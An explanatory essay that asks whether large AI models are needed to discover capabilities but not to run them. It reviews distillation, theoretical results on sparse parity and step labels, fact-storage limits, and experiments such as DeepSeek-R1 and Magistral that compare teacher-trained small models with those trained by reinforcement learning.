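# Are large AI models needed to discover capabilities but not to run them?

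## The claim and what would test it

A language model is a program that predicts text, and the usual measure of its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Bigger models have generally been more capable, but by the summer of 2024 companies were releasing small models, most recently OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that could do what only much larger ones had done a year or two earlier. That July, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, offered an explanation in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog: "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller".

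Karpathy's reason is that web text mixes facts with examples of people thinking something through. Developers train a model to continue passages from the web, which Karpathy likened to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary pages of the internet. To do well, the model must store a vast number of facts, which takes parameters. Developers would rather have the examples of thinking, but these are "entangled" with the facts, so the model learns both. A large model can help to separate them by rewriting the pages into cleaner training material. The next model learns from this material and then helps to prepare text for its successor. Karpathy called this a staircase and expected it to end in a "perfect training set" that would make even GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, strong by 2024 standards. GPT-2 might still score slightly lower on tests of knowledge, since it would not remember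 all of its chemistry. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reported that Karpathy was betting on models that think reliably and are "very very small".

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy estimated that a small "cognitive core", which would reason well and look up most facts, would have about a billion parameters. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought a billion might be too many, given how fast models had already shrunk. Karpathy added that almost any small model in use has learned from a larger one. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, made much the same point in February 2026 in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, saying that "you have to have the frontier model" before you can make a good small one from it. Both know the industry's practice from the inside, but neither described an attempt to make a good small model without a large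 one.

Later evidence supports one part of Karpathy's reasoning, that better training text can greatly improve a small model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with public recipes for building models from the same years, and trained a small model on each pairing. Moving from the oldest text to the newest had the same effect as multiplying the computing budget by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest. The training runs used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the result may not hold for larger runs. It also does not show that a large model is needed to produce better text. The newer collections came from broader scraping and from better extraction and filtering, which do not always require one.

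Karpathy claims that discovering a capability takes scale but running it afterwards does not. Discovery here means the first time any AI system shows the capability. He makes an exception for facts, which take up room in any model. Either half of the claim could be true without the other. The half about running is much easier to test, because a small model that has a capability settles the question for that capability, no matter who or what taught the model. The half about discovery is harder to test, because the fact that a large model showed a capability first doesn't tell us whether a small one could have.

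### How one model learns from another

A language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. (Strictly, it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) During training, a program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is near zero if that probability was near one, and grows as the probability falls. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves to the next word. After trillions of words, the result is a base model, which can continue text but has had no further training for particular tasks. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In this stage the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an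 automatic check marks the result, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely.

Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of an already trained model, the teacher. Those outputs can take three forms.

The richest training signal a teacher model can give a student is its full list of next-token probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave distillation its name, pointed out that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The teacher's probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets, include this information, while the label "BMW" leaves it out.

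The student's loss is then a weighted mix:

student loss = (1 − a) × text loss + a × teacher loss

The text loss is the ordinary loss described above. To compute the teacher loss, the program multiplies the teacher's probability for each word in the vocabulary by minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that word, then adds up the results. The weight a lies between 0 (no teacher) and 1 (teacher only). Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the passage is "She poured the tea into the", and the next word in the text is "cup".

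| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| mug | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Text loss | | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Teacher loss | | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Mixed loss, a = 0.5 | | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Student B has learned that people pour tea into mugs more often than into pianos. The text loss is the same for both students because both gave "cup" the same probability, so only the teacher loss shows the difference between them. With ordinary text, a student would have to train on many sentences about tea before the difference showed.

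Hinton and colleagues also divided the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number called the temperature, which flattens the distribution so that unlikely answers count for more. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for "piano" would rise from 1% to about 7%. One of their experiments with handwritten digits shows how much information soft targets can carry. They removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one correction to the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used the same mixed loss for language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* and found that setting a to 1 did about as well as the best mixture.

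A second channel is synthetic text, which the teacher writes or rewrites and the student trains on with the ordinary text loss. Karpathy's cleaned-up internet would work this way. The student gets only one word at each position, while soft targets would provide the teacher's probabilities for every possible word. But anyone who can query the teacher can use this method, because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

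The third channel, reasoning traces, is also text, but it includes the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A student trained on traces gets the method along with the result. Google Cloud sells this kind of training as the *Gemini Distillation Service*, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash learns from both the final responses and the "raw thoughts" of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek also used traces from its R1 model to train small models.

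A teacher model can save so much effort because it gives more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning does. If a student model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and gets no reward, it learns that 21 was wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that it does not learn whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher can score every token of it. Qwen3's developers report that this took about a tenth of the computing hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results for their family of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

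### Size, compute and search

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the compute used for training, or the compute used for search, and the claim is different for each.

Parameter count largely determines how much compute a model needs to run, at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. The claim that large models aren't needed to run capabilities is therefore mainly about parameter count. But a model a tenth the size that writes ten times as much before it answers needs about the same compute, so a small model that reasons at length may save less than its size suggests.

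Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, commonly estimated at six per parameter per token of training text. A model with few parameters can therefore use a lot of training compute if it trains on enough text. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses as much as one with 20 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. A common rule of thumb for a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Busbridge and colleagues note that developers who want a model that needs little compute to run go far beyond that, training on many trillions of tokens.

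Search means producing attempts, checking them and discarding most of them. Reinforcement learning is a form of search, and its compute counts towards the model's own training total. Developers' failed runs and abandoned ideas are also search, but they are not counted in any model's total. The essayist Gwern lists trial and error as a separate ingredient of progress, alongside compute and data. The amount of search can also change independently of model size. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the leading models had become somewhat smaller because laboratories were shifting compute from the first, text-predicting stage of training to reinforcement learning and other later stages. If a capability first appears in a large model after an enormous amount of search, that alone does not show whether the size or the search was essential.

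### How strong a "needed"?

People who say that small models need large ones may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the large model came first and the small one learned from it. Karpathy's and Dean's descriptions of industry practice establish this much. A stronger claim is that a small model could gain the same capabilities without a large one, but at greater expense. The strongest is that a small model can't gain them without a large one.

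For plain text prediction, the evidence favours the economic meaning. Busbridge and colleagues trained teacher and student models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it was better to use the same compute to train the student directly. With enough data or compute, ordinary training brought the student to as low a loss as distillation could. However, they measured average loss on web text, which may barely reflect a rare skill such as writing a long proof.

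Writers make the strongest form of the claim about reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says, "The bottleneck for small models is exploration, not representation". On this view, a small network can hold a reasoning strategy but cannot find one by trial and error. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) calls distillation "a necessary ingredient for strong performance at smaller scales", based on comparisons in which students outscored models of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning. In one comparison, from the French company Mistral, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91. Training without a teacher therefore did less than two points worse with Mistral's methods and budget, which is far from showing that small models cannot learn to reason without a teacher.

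A small model's need for a larger teacher could also disappear if training methods improve. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) tested a speech recognition network with a single hidden layer of processing units, when the best networks had several. Trained on labelled recordings, this shallow network got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong. Trained on nine deeper networks' combined scores for the same recordings, it got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a deep network of its own size (21.9%). The shallow network could therefore represent the better solution, but training on labels had not found it. Ba and Caruana attributed this to the training methods of the day and thought better ones might make the teacher unnecessary.

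A test that separates the three meanings would measure whether an equally small model could have reached the capability without the larger one, and what resources that would take. Hinton and colleagues ran a small version of this test on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets. Some of that 72-error difference may come from other differences in training. The large network trained with two aids against overfitting, random silencing of units and limits on the size of its weights, and on images shifted by a pixel or two. The small network that trained alone had none of these.

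A fair test trains a small model without a teacher, using the best known methods and a budget that includes a share of the teacher's. The training text must also exclude other models' writing, since learning from it would amount to having a teacher. One success would refute the claim that a small model can acquire that capability only from a teacher, whereas a failure would show only that the budget or the method was not enough.

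### What taught the best model?

Not every good student model can have had a better teacher, because the best model in existence had none. At least one model must have acquired its abilities from human writing, from trial and error, or from a teacher no better than itself. Defenders of the claim can reply that only large models can do this. The reply is consistent, but the claim then depends entirely on an assertion about size that the success of distillation does not support.

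Karpathy's staircase requires more, since each model on it has to help produce a successor better than itself. This is plausible because a model that sorts and rewrites human text passes on knowledge it did not have to come up with, and an automatic check on a mathematics answer supplies information that no model needed to have beforehand. Busbridge and colleagues also found that some student models reached a lower loss than their teachers.

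With recent training methods, a better teacher need not be a bigger model. Hugging Face describes how several developers in 2026 take one base model, train separate copies of it by reinforcement learning to specialise in mathematics, code or other fields, and then distil the copies into a single student of the same size. In other cases the teacher is an earlier version of the student. For Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, the teacher is the student itself with a hint added to its input. These methods do not show that small models can acquire such skills on their own, because the specialists gained theirs through a great deal of search and many of the models involved are very large.

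An experiment could address the objection by training models of several sizes on the same human text and the same checkable problems, all without a teacher. It would record how many attempts each size makes before the capability appears. If the small models still lack the capability after many times as many attempts as the large ones needed, size itself matters for discovery. If they acquire it after more attempts, the large model only reduced the amount of search needed. The histories of real systems could also help by showing what the first model with a given capability learned from, but those histories have gaps. Dean told Latent Space that Google has many kinds of models, including internal ones it does not necessarily plan to release, so the public record may omit both the first system to show a capability and the teacher behind a later one.

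## Theory: why a skill can be cheap to run and expensive to find

A network can represent a function if some setting of its parameters computes it, but training may not find that setting, as happened with Ba and Caruana's shallow speech network. Theorists have studied a much more extreme case, a puzzle that a network with six hidden units can solve but that is hard to learn with ordinary training.

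### Six switches out of a hundred

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the puzzle, called sparse parity, as a light bulb with a panel of switches. Suppose the panel has 100 switches and only 6 control the bulb. Flipping any one of the 6 changes whether the bulb is on, while the other 94 do nothing. The learner sees many random settings of the panel, each with the state of the bulb, and has to predict whether the bulb is on for new settings.

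A very small network can do this. Let s be the number of working switches that are up, and say the bulb is on when s is odd. Six hidden units output s, s − 1, s − 2, s − 3, s − 4 and s − 5, with any negative value replaced by zero. Adding these outputs with weights of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and −2 gives 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. For s = 3, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

The hard part is finding which switches work. There are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose 6 switches from 100. Each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so a little over 30 examples usually contain enough information to identify the right one. But a learner can't tell when it is nearly right. If it has found five of the six switches, it still predicts the bulb correctly only half the time, because the sixth reverses the answer in half of the examples. Training works by following partial improvements, and this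 puzzle has almost none.

Edelman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resources training needs to find the switches. The bound applies to the product of three numbers: parameters, training updates and (roughly) examples per update. Unless that product exceeds half the number of possible subsets times the desired chance of success, training learns nothing about at least one choice of switches. For the 100-switch panel and an even chance of success, the threshold is about 300 million. A developer can reach it with a bigger network, longer training or more data, or can accept worse odds and try many times. The bound covers training by noisy gradient steps, which is how developers train neural networks, but not every algorithm. If the labels contain no errors, a program that solves systems of linear equations can find the switches from little more than 100 examples.

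They also ran about 200,000 training runs on puzzles of this kind, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks (those with more hidden units) succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Each unit starts with random connections, so a wider network is more likely to have some units that start near a useful combination of switches. Narrow networks can learn the puzzle too, but they need more data. In one theorem, a network whose width does not grow with the number of switches succeeds if the dataset grows as roughly the seventh power of that number. At the other extreme, the dataset grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of switches, but the width has to grow as its sixth power. For this puzzle, a large network is therefore one of several ways to make the search succeed.

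### Labels for the steps

The search takes far less computation if each example also includes the intermediate results. Suppose the first label records whether one working switch is up, the second records whether the number of up switches among the first two working switches is odd, and so on to the sixth. The first label has only 100 candidate switches. Given that label, the second depends on just one more switch, so it also has at most 100 candidates. The six steps together leave at most 600 candidates to check, about two million times fewer than the number of subsets. Each step can also be checked separately, because the right candidate always fits the label and a wrong one fits half the time. A dozen examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

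*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved a more general result. In its version of the puzzle, half of the switches matter, and the labels give the parity of pairs of those switches, then of pairs of pairs, up to the final answer. A simple network trained with these labels learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of switches, whereas standard gradient descent without them needs exponentially many. The paper extended the result to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, using the output of each logic gate as a label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learning algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone.

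During training, the network receives the correct result of each earlier step, but afterwards it has to use its own results, which may be wrong. The proof shows that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of six steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 6% of the time.

The gap also appeared in practice when Wies and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the size of Google's BERT-base. With 32 switches, a model trained without intermediate labels had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps, while one trained with them learned the task easily.

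A reasoning trace can supply such labels, which helps explain why a student might learn from traces what it could not learn from answers alone. But the theorem assumes a correct label for every step, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would be enough. The proof also uses a wide network, so it does not show that a small network would learn as easily. The labels can come from any source, so a textbook with full worked solutions would do as well as a large model's traces.

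### What a teacher can pass on

A teacher that gives only correct final answers adds nothing to data that already include them. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with the 100-switch puzzle, using a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and a student with 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for almost 10 million training steps, then rose to nearly perfect over about a million more. From then on, its outputs nearly matched the labels in the data. Each input in sparse parity has one certain answer, so a finished teacher's soft targets contain no extra information.

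For a short period while the teacher's accuracy was rising, its outputs did correlate with each of the six working switches separately, so the student could learn from them which switches mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students first on one saved copy of the teacher from around this period and then on the finished teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy when the copy came from the middle of the rise, but not when it came from the beginning or the end.

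The less accurate teacher was therefore more useful. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that with a suitable intermediate copy, the number of examples the student needs grows as the square of the number of switches. With only a nearly perfect teacher, it can grow as the fifth power, so doubling the number of switches can multiply the required data by 32 instead of 4. They saw a similar benefit in models trained to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books, where a small student became more accurate when it learned from a series of intermediate copies.

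In ordinary text, unlike in the switch puzzle, the next word is often uncertain, and a finished teacher can help a student learn despite that uncertainty. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, analysed two simple models in which the student has fewer parameters than the teacher. They proved that the student reaches the same solution with or without the teacher. In one of the models, a standard form of regression, the teacher always makes training more efficient because its predictions average out the randomness of individual labels. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on a larger one's predictions, it needed fewer steps than with the text alone, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. These results fit Busbridge and colleagues' finding that a student can catch up without a teacher if it has enough data. But training can't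 get stuck at a poor solution in either mathematical model, while there may be many such solutions when a model learns to reason.

A more general theory comes from Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*. It starts with a teacher f, a set of allowed student models, and sample inputs drawn from an unknown distribution. A distillation algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a student g for which

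P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

where x is a new input from the same distribution. In other words, the student very probably disagrees with the teacher on no more than a fraction ε of inputs. An ordinary learning algorithm would see only the teacher's answers to the sample inputs. Here the algorithm gets the teacher itself, with all its weights, and can run it on any input. A company's customers rarely have that much access.

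An algorithm that can ask the teacher questions can efficiently find a rule that depends on only a few switches. It starts with two settings of the panel that get different answers from the teacher. At least one of the switches that differ between them must matter. The algorithm changes half of these switches and asks again, and the answer shows which half contains one that matters. About seven rounds of halving narrow 100 switches down to one. After finding the other five in the same way, the algorithm asks about all 64 combinations of the six and has the complete rule. This takes on the order of a hundred questions and no training data. Learning such a rule from noisy examples takes on the order of 100^6, or a trillion, operations. Theorists have proved this for a restricted class of algorithms that includes noisy gradient training, and conjecture that it holds for all algorithms.

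Boix-Adserà also used a network's internal activity to extract decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions. For trees five questions deep with 100 input variables, the method reproduced four out of five networks' trees almost perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. It checked about 0.02% of the candidates that a brute-force search would check.

These results support "learn first, distil later", but they don't account for what it takes to train the teacher. The students are also explicit rules and trees, whereas a small language model would have to learn by gradient training. The student's capacity also limits what it can learn from the teacher. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this limit in a simple classification model, where a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent.

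### The arithmetic of trial and error

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has no labels for the steps, so the model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all G attempts in a batch fail is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

Evaluators call this quantity pass@k, with k in place of G. For p = 0.001 and G = 16, it is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%.

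| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Average number of batches until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 1.2 |

Many current methods compare the attempts in a batch with each other. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the computation is wasted. A model in the bottom row of the table learns something from most batches, while one in the top row learns almost nothing.

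Small differences in skill can produce gaps this large when a problem has many steps. Suppose a solution takes six steps, and a stronger model gets each one right 70% of the time while a weaker model gets each one right 30% of the time. The stronger model then solves the whole problem in 11.8% of attempts and the weaker one in 0.07%. In a batch of 16 attempts, the stronger model has an 87% chance of at least one success and the weaker model about 1%. An advantage of just over two to one on each step becomes about 160 to one on the whole problem. This may partly explain why DeepSeek had little success with reinforcement learning on small models.

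The formula contains no term for model size, however. A developer whose model succeeds once in a thousand attempts can get even odds of a success by making 693 attempts instead of 16. Starting with easier problems raises p, and so do worked examples in the earlier training text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines the effect of worked examples on the parity puzzle, using training text that consists mostly of bare answers, with a few long solutions that show the steps. Without enormous amounts of data or computation, the model does not learn the task by predicting this text, but it does learn it through reinforcement learning afterwards, as its answers get longer. For a simplified model, the paper proves that learning is efficient as long as the share of worked solutions is not exponentially small in the number of bits. A small model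 trained on the right text could therefore start with a higher p than a large model trained without it.

### Extra parameters that help and then go

Even before this debate centred on language models, there was evidence that a network can use extra parameters during training and lose them afterwards. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the thinned networks again. These reached about the same accuracy as the full networks in about as many steps, and the best of them learned faster and reached higher accuracy. The hypothesis is that a large random network contains small subnetworks with lucky starting values, like winning tickets in a lottery.

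Frankle and Carbin found the winning tickets by training the full network first. Still, a thinned network learned from the original data without a teacher. It used nothing from the large network except a choice of connections and their starting values.

*Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that larger Transformers learned faster, both per training step and in elapsed time, and lost less accuracy when compressed. It therefore recommended that developers with a limited training budget train a large model and compress it heavily. This advice concerns the cost of training, and a company that will run a model billions of times may prefer to spend more on training a small one.

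Later work on sparse parity explained how the lottery idea could work. Edelman and colleagues showed that units with lucky starting connections need fewer examples to find the right switches, and that a wider network is more likely to contain such units. They also found that wider networks usually did better on 16 real datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets when data were scarce. Panigrahi and colleagues found that in Transformers, adding attention heads, which process the input in parallel, sped up the learning of parity more than making each head larger did. When trained with well-chosen copies of the teacher saved partway through its training, a student with 4 heads learned as fast as a teacher with 32, without the extra heads that had helped the teacher's search.

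### Facts take up room

Facts are different because a model has to store each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much language models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. They chose details such as birth date, university and employer at random so that a model could not infer them from anything else. After seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

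At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In these biographies, a birth date has 67,200 possible values and takes about 16 bits. The birth city, university, field of study and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person. The city where the person works adds no bits because the employer determines it. The model could therefore store these details for more than 120 million people, if it stored nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model.

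Real models do worse than this. They stored only about 1 bit per parameter of facts that appeared 100 times in training, so the 3-billion-parameter model would hold 3 billion bits. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did no harm, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, or 2.1 billion bits for the whole model. Junk text did the most damage. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Cleaner text of the kind Karpathy wants could therefore let a small model hold many more facts, although its capacity would still be limited.

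Evidence from released models also suggests that newer models need about as many parameters to store facts as older ones did. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on factual questions that ranged from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Each tenfold increase in size added a similar amount to the score. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores for models of the same size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the size needed for factual knowledge had fallen as fast as the size needed for general benchmark skills, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably exaggerates the link with size, but it is hard to see how this could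 hide a strong trend over time.

A model can still store many facts without needing much computation to run. A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its parameters in memory but uses only some of them to produce each token, so it needs far less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model could use just 8.8% of its parameters at a time and lose only a factor of 1.3 in storage capacity compared with an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

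The VibeThinker paper, which describes a small reasoning model, also proposes that reasoning fits into few parameters while broad knowledge does not. The two aren't sharply separated, because a proof may depend on an obscure theorem that a model too small to store it has to look up or derive.

### Does the guide have to be larger?

None of these theorems requires the guide to be a larger network. The intermediate labels in Wies and colleagues' proofs could come from a person or an ordinary computer program. Boix-Adserà's method for finding the switches works on a teacher of any size or design. In Panigrahi and colleagues' theorem, the student benefits because the teacher's outputs midway through training are correlated with the right switches. A wide teacher reaches that point sooner, but narrow networks can also learn parity from enough data, so a small teacher trained for longer might provide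 the same help.

A teacher model can also help when it is the same size as the student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) discusses self-distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher with an identical design and sometimes outperforms it. The advantage is largest when training data are scarce, so a teacher helps partly by letting the student learn more from limited data.

A theoretical result also favours strong teachers. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression, a much simpler setting than a language model, and finds that a strong teacher lets a weak student learn fine patterns that it could not learn from the raw data. In this theory, the number of patterns a model can learn from N examples grows as N^(1/α), where α is larger for weaker models. If α is 2 for the teacher and 4 for the student, then, ignoring constant factors, the teacher learns 1,000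 patterns from a million examples and the student learns about 32. The student would need a trillion examples to learn 1,000 patterns alone. That may be more data than any developer will ever have, but the obstacle is the amount of data, and lowering the student's α would overcome it just as a teacher would.

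## Experiments that train small models with and without a teacher

A small model might learn to reason without a larger one if it makes enough attempts, but developers can't work out from theory how many it needs. Several experiments from 2025 give a rough idea. In these experiments, one copy of a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning traces, and another copy learns through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

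Most of these experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's contest has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Evaluators usually have a model try each problem many times and report pass@1, the average share of correct answers. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

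### DeepSeek's comparison

In the best-known experiment, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. The score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a more readable successor, R1, which scored 79.8%.

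DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models. About 600,000 are reasoning traces, mostly in mathematics and programming. A partly trained version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained six models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on these samples, without using reinforcement learning.

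Even the smallest student scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, while GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024, scored 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require a lot of knowledge, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%, which fits Karpathy's exception for facts.

To test whether a student could have done as well without R1, DeepSeek trained another copy of one of the base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of more than 5 million attempts. This copy reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the copy that learned from R1's traces reached 72.6%. The distilled copy also led by 17 points on programming problems and by 7 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, it led by less than 3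 points.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation works very well, while reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It also concluded that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This second conclusion is close to Karpathy's claim about discovery.

R1-Zero's results give that claim some support. R1-Zero and the 32-billion-parameter model made about the same number of attempts under nearly the same training method, and R1-Zero finished 31 points higher. But the larger model was not trained with more compute. R1-Zero is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The *Qwen3 Technical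 Report* (2025) states that Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, which implies about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, the smaller model's base. The same rule gives about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The two models differed in total parameters, training text, and the maximum length of an answer. The smaller model's limit stayed at 32,768 tokens, while DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at that point. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that R1-Zero did better because it was bigger.

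### A failure and a success at 7 billion parameters

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME problems. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not become more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. It advised other researchers to use "sufficiently large and expressive models" for this kind of training.

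*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a successful run of trial-and-error training on a 7-billion-parameter model. This is evidence against the minimum size for learning to reason this way that the other results seem to show, somewhere between 16 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's release and so could not have been in its training text, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

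One model with 7 billion parameters failed and another, Qwen2-Math, succeeded, so a minimum size can't explain the difference. Qwen2-Math more likely succeeded because its earlier training in mathematics gave it a better chance of solving a problem at the start, and so more successes to learn from.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also found that small models can learn this way. It ran reinforcement learning on ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. It reported the first "aha moment" seen in small models outside the Qwen family. DeepSeek had used this phrase for the point when R1-Zero began to stop mid-solution and rethink its work.

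Still, 22.3% is far below the 55.5% that DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored on the same contest. Part of the gap may come from the distilled model's newer base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek did not train models with and without a teacher from the same base at this size.

### Later comparisons

*Magistral* (2025), which Mistral published five months after DeepSeek released R1, contradicted DeepSeek's conclusion about small models. Mistral trained its 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3, in three ways. The version trained on the traces of a stronger model, Magistral Medium, scored 65.4% on the 2024 AIME. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 65.8%, and the version trained on the traces and then with reinforcement learning scored 70.7%.

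Reinforcement learning alone did better than traces alone on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and worse on the 2025 AIME and on programming. *Scale or Reason?* gives averages for this experiment that differ by just under two points, but two of the nine scores averaged come from letting the model answer 64 times and taking the most common answer. Without those two scores, the averages are 54.2 for traces alone and 53.8 for reinforcement learning alone, so the choice between them made almost no difference to the accuracy of single answers. Combining the two raised the same average to 58.2, so the teacher's traces were still useful to Mistral as an addition to reinforcement learning.

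A larger model did play a small part in the version without traces, by helping to choose the training problems, but it wrote none of the solutions that the student learned from. Mistral began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and wanted those that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. The larger model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times to produce a first selection. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on this selection, then used it to regrade the whole collection, which left 38,000 problems.

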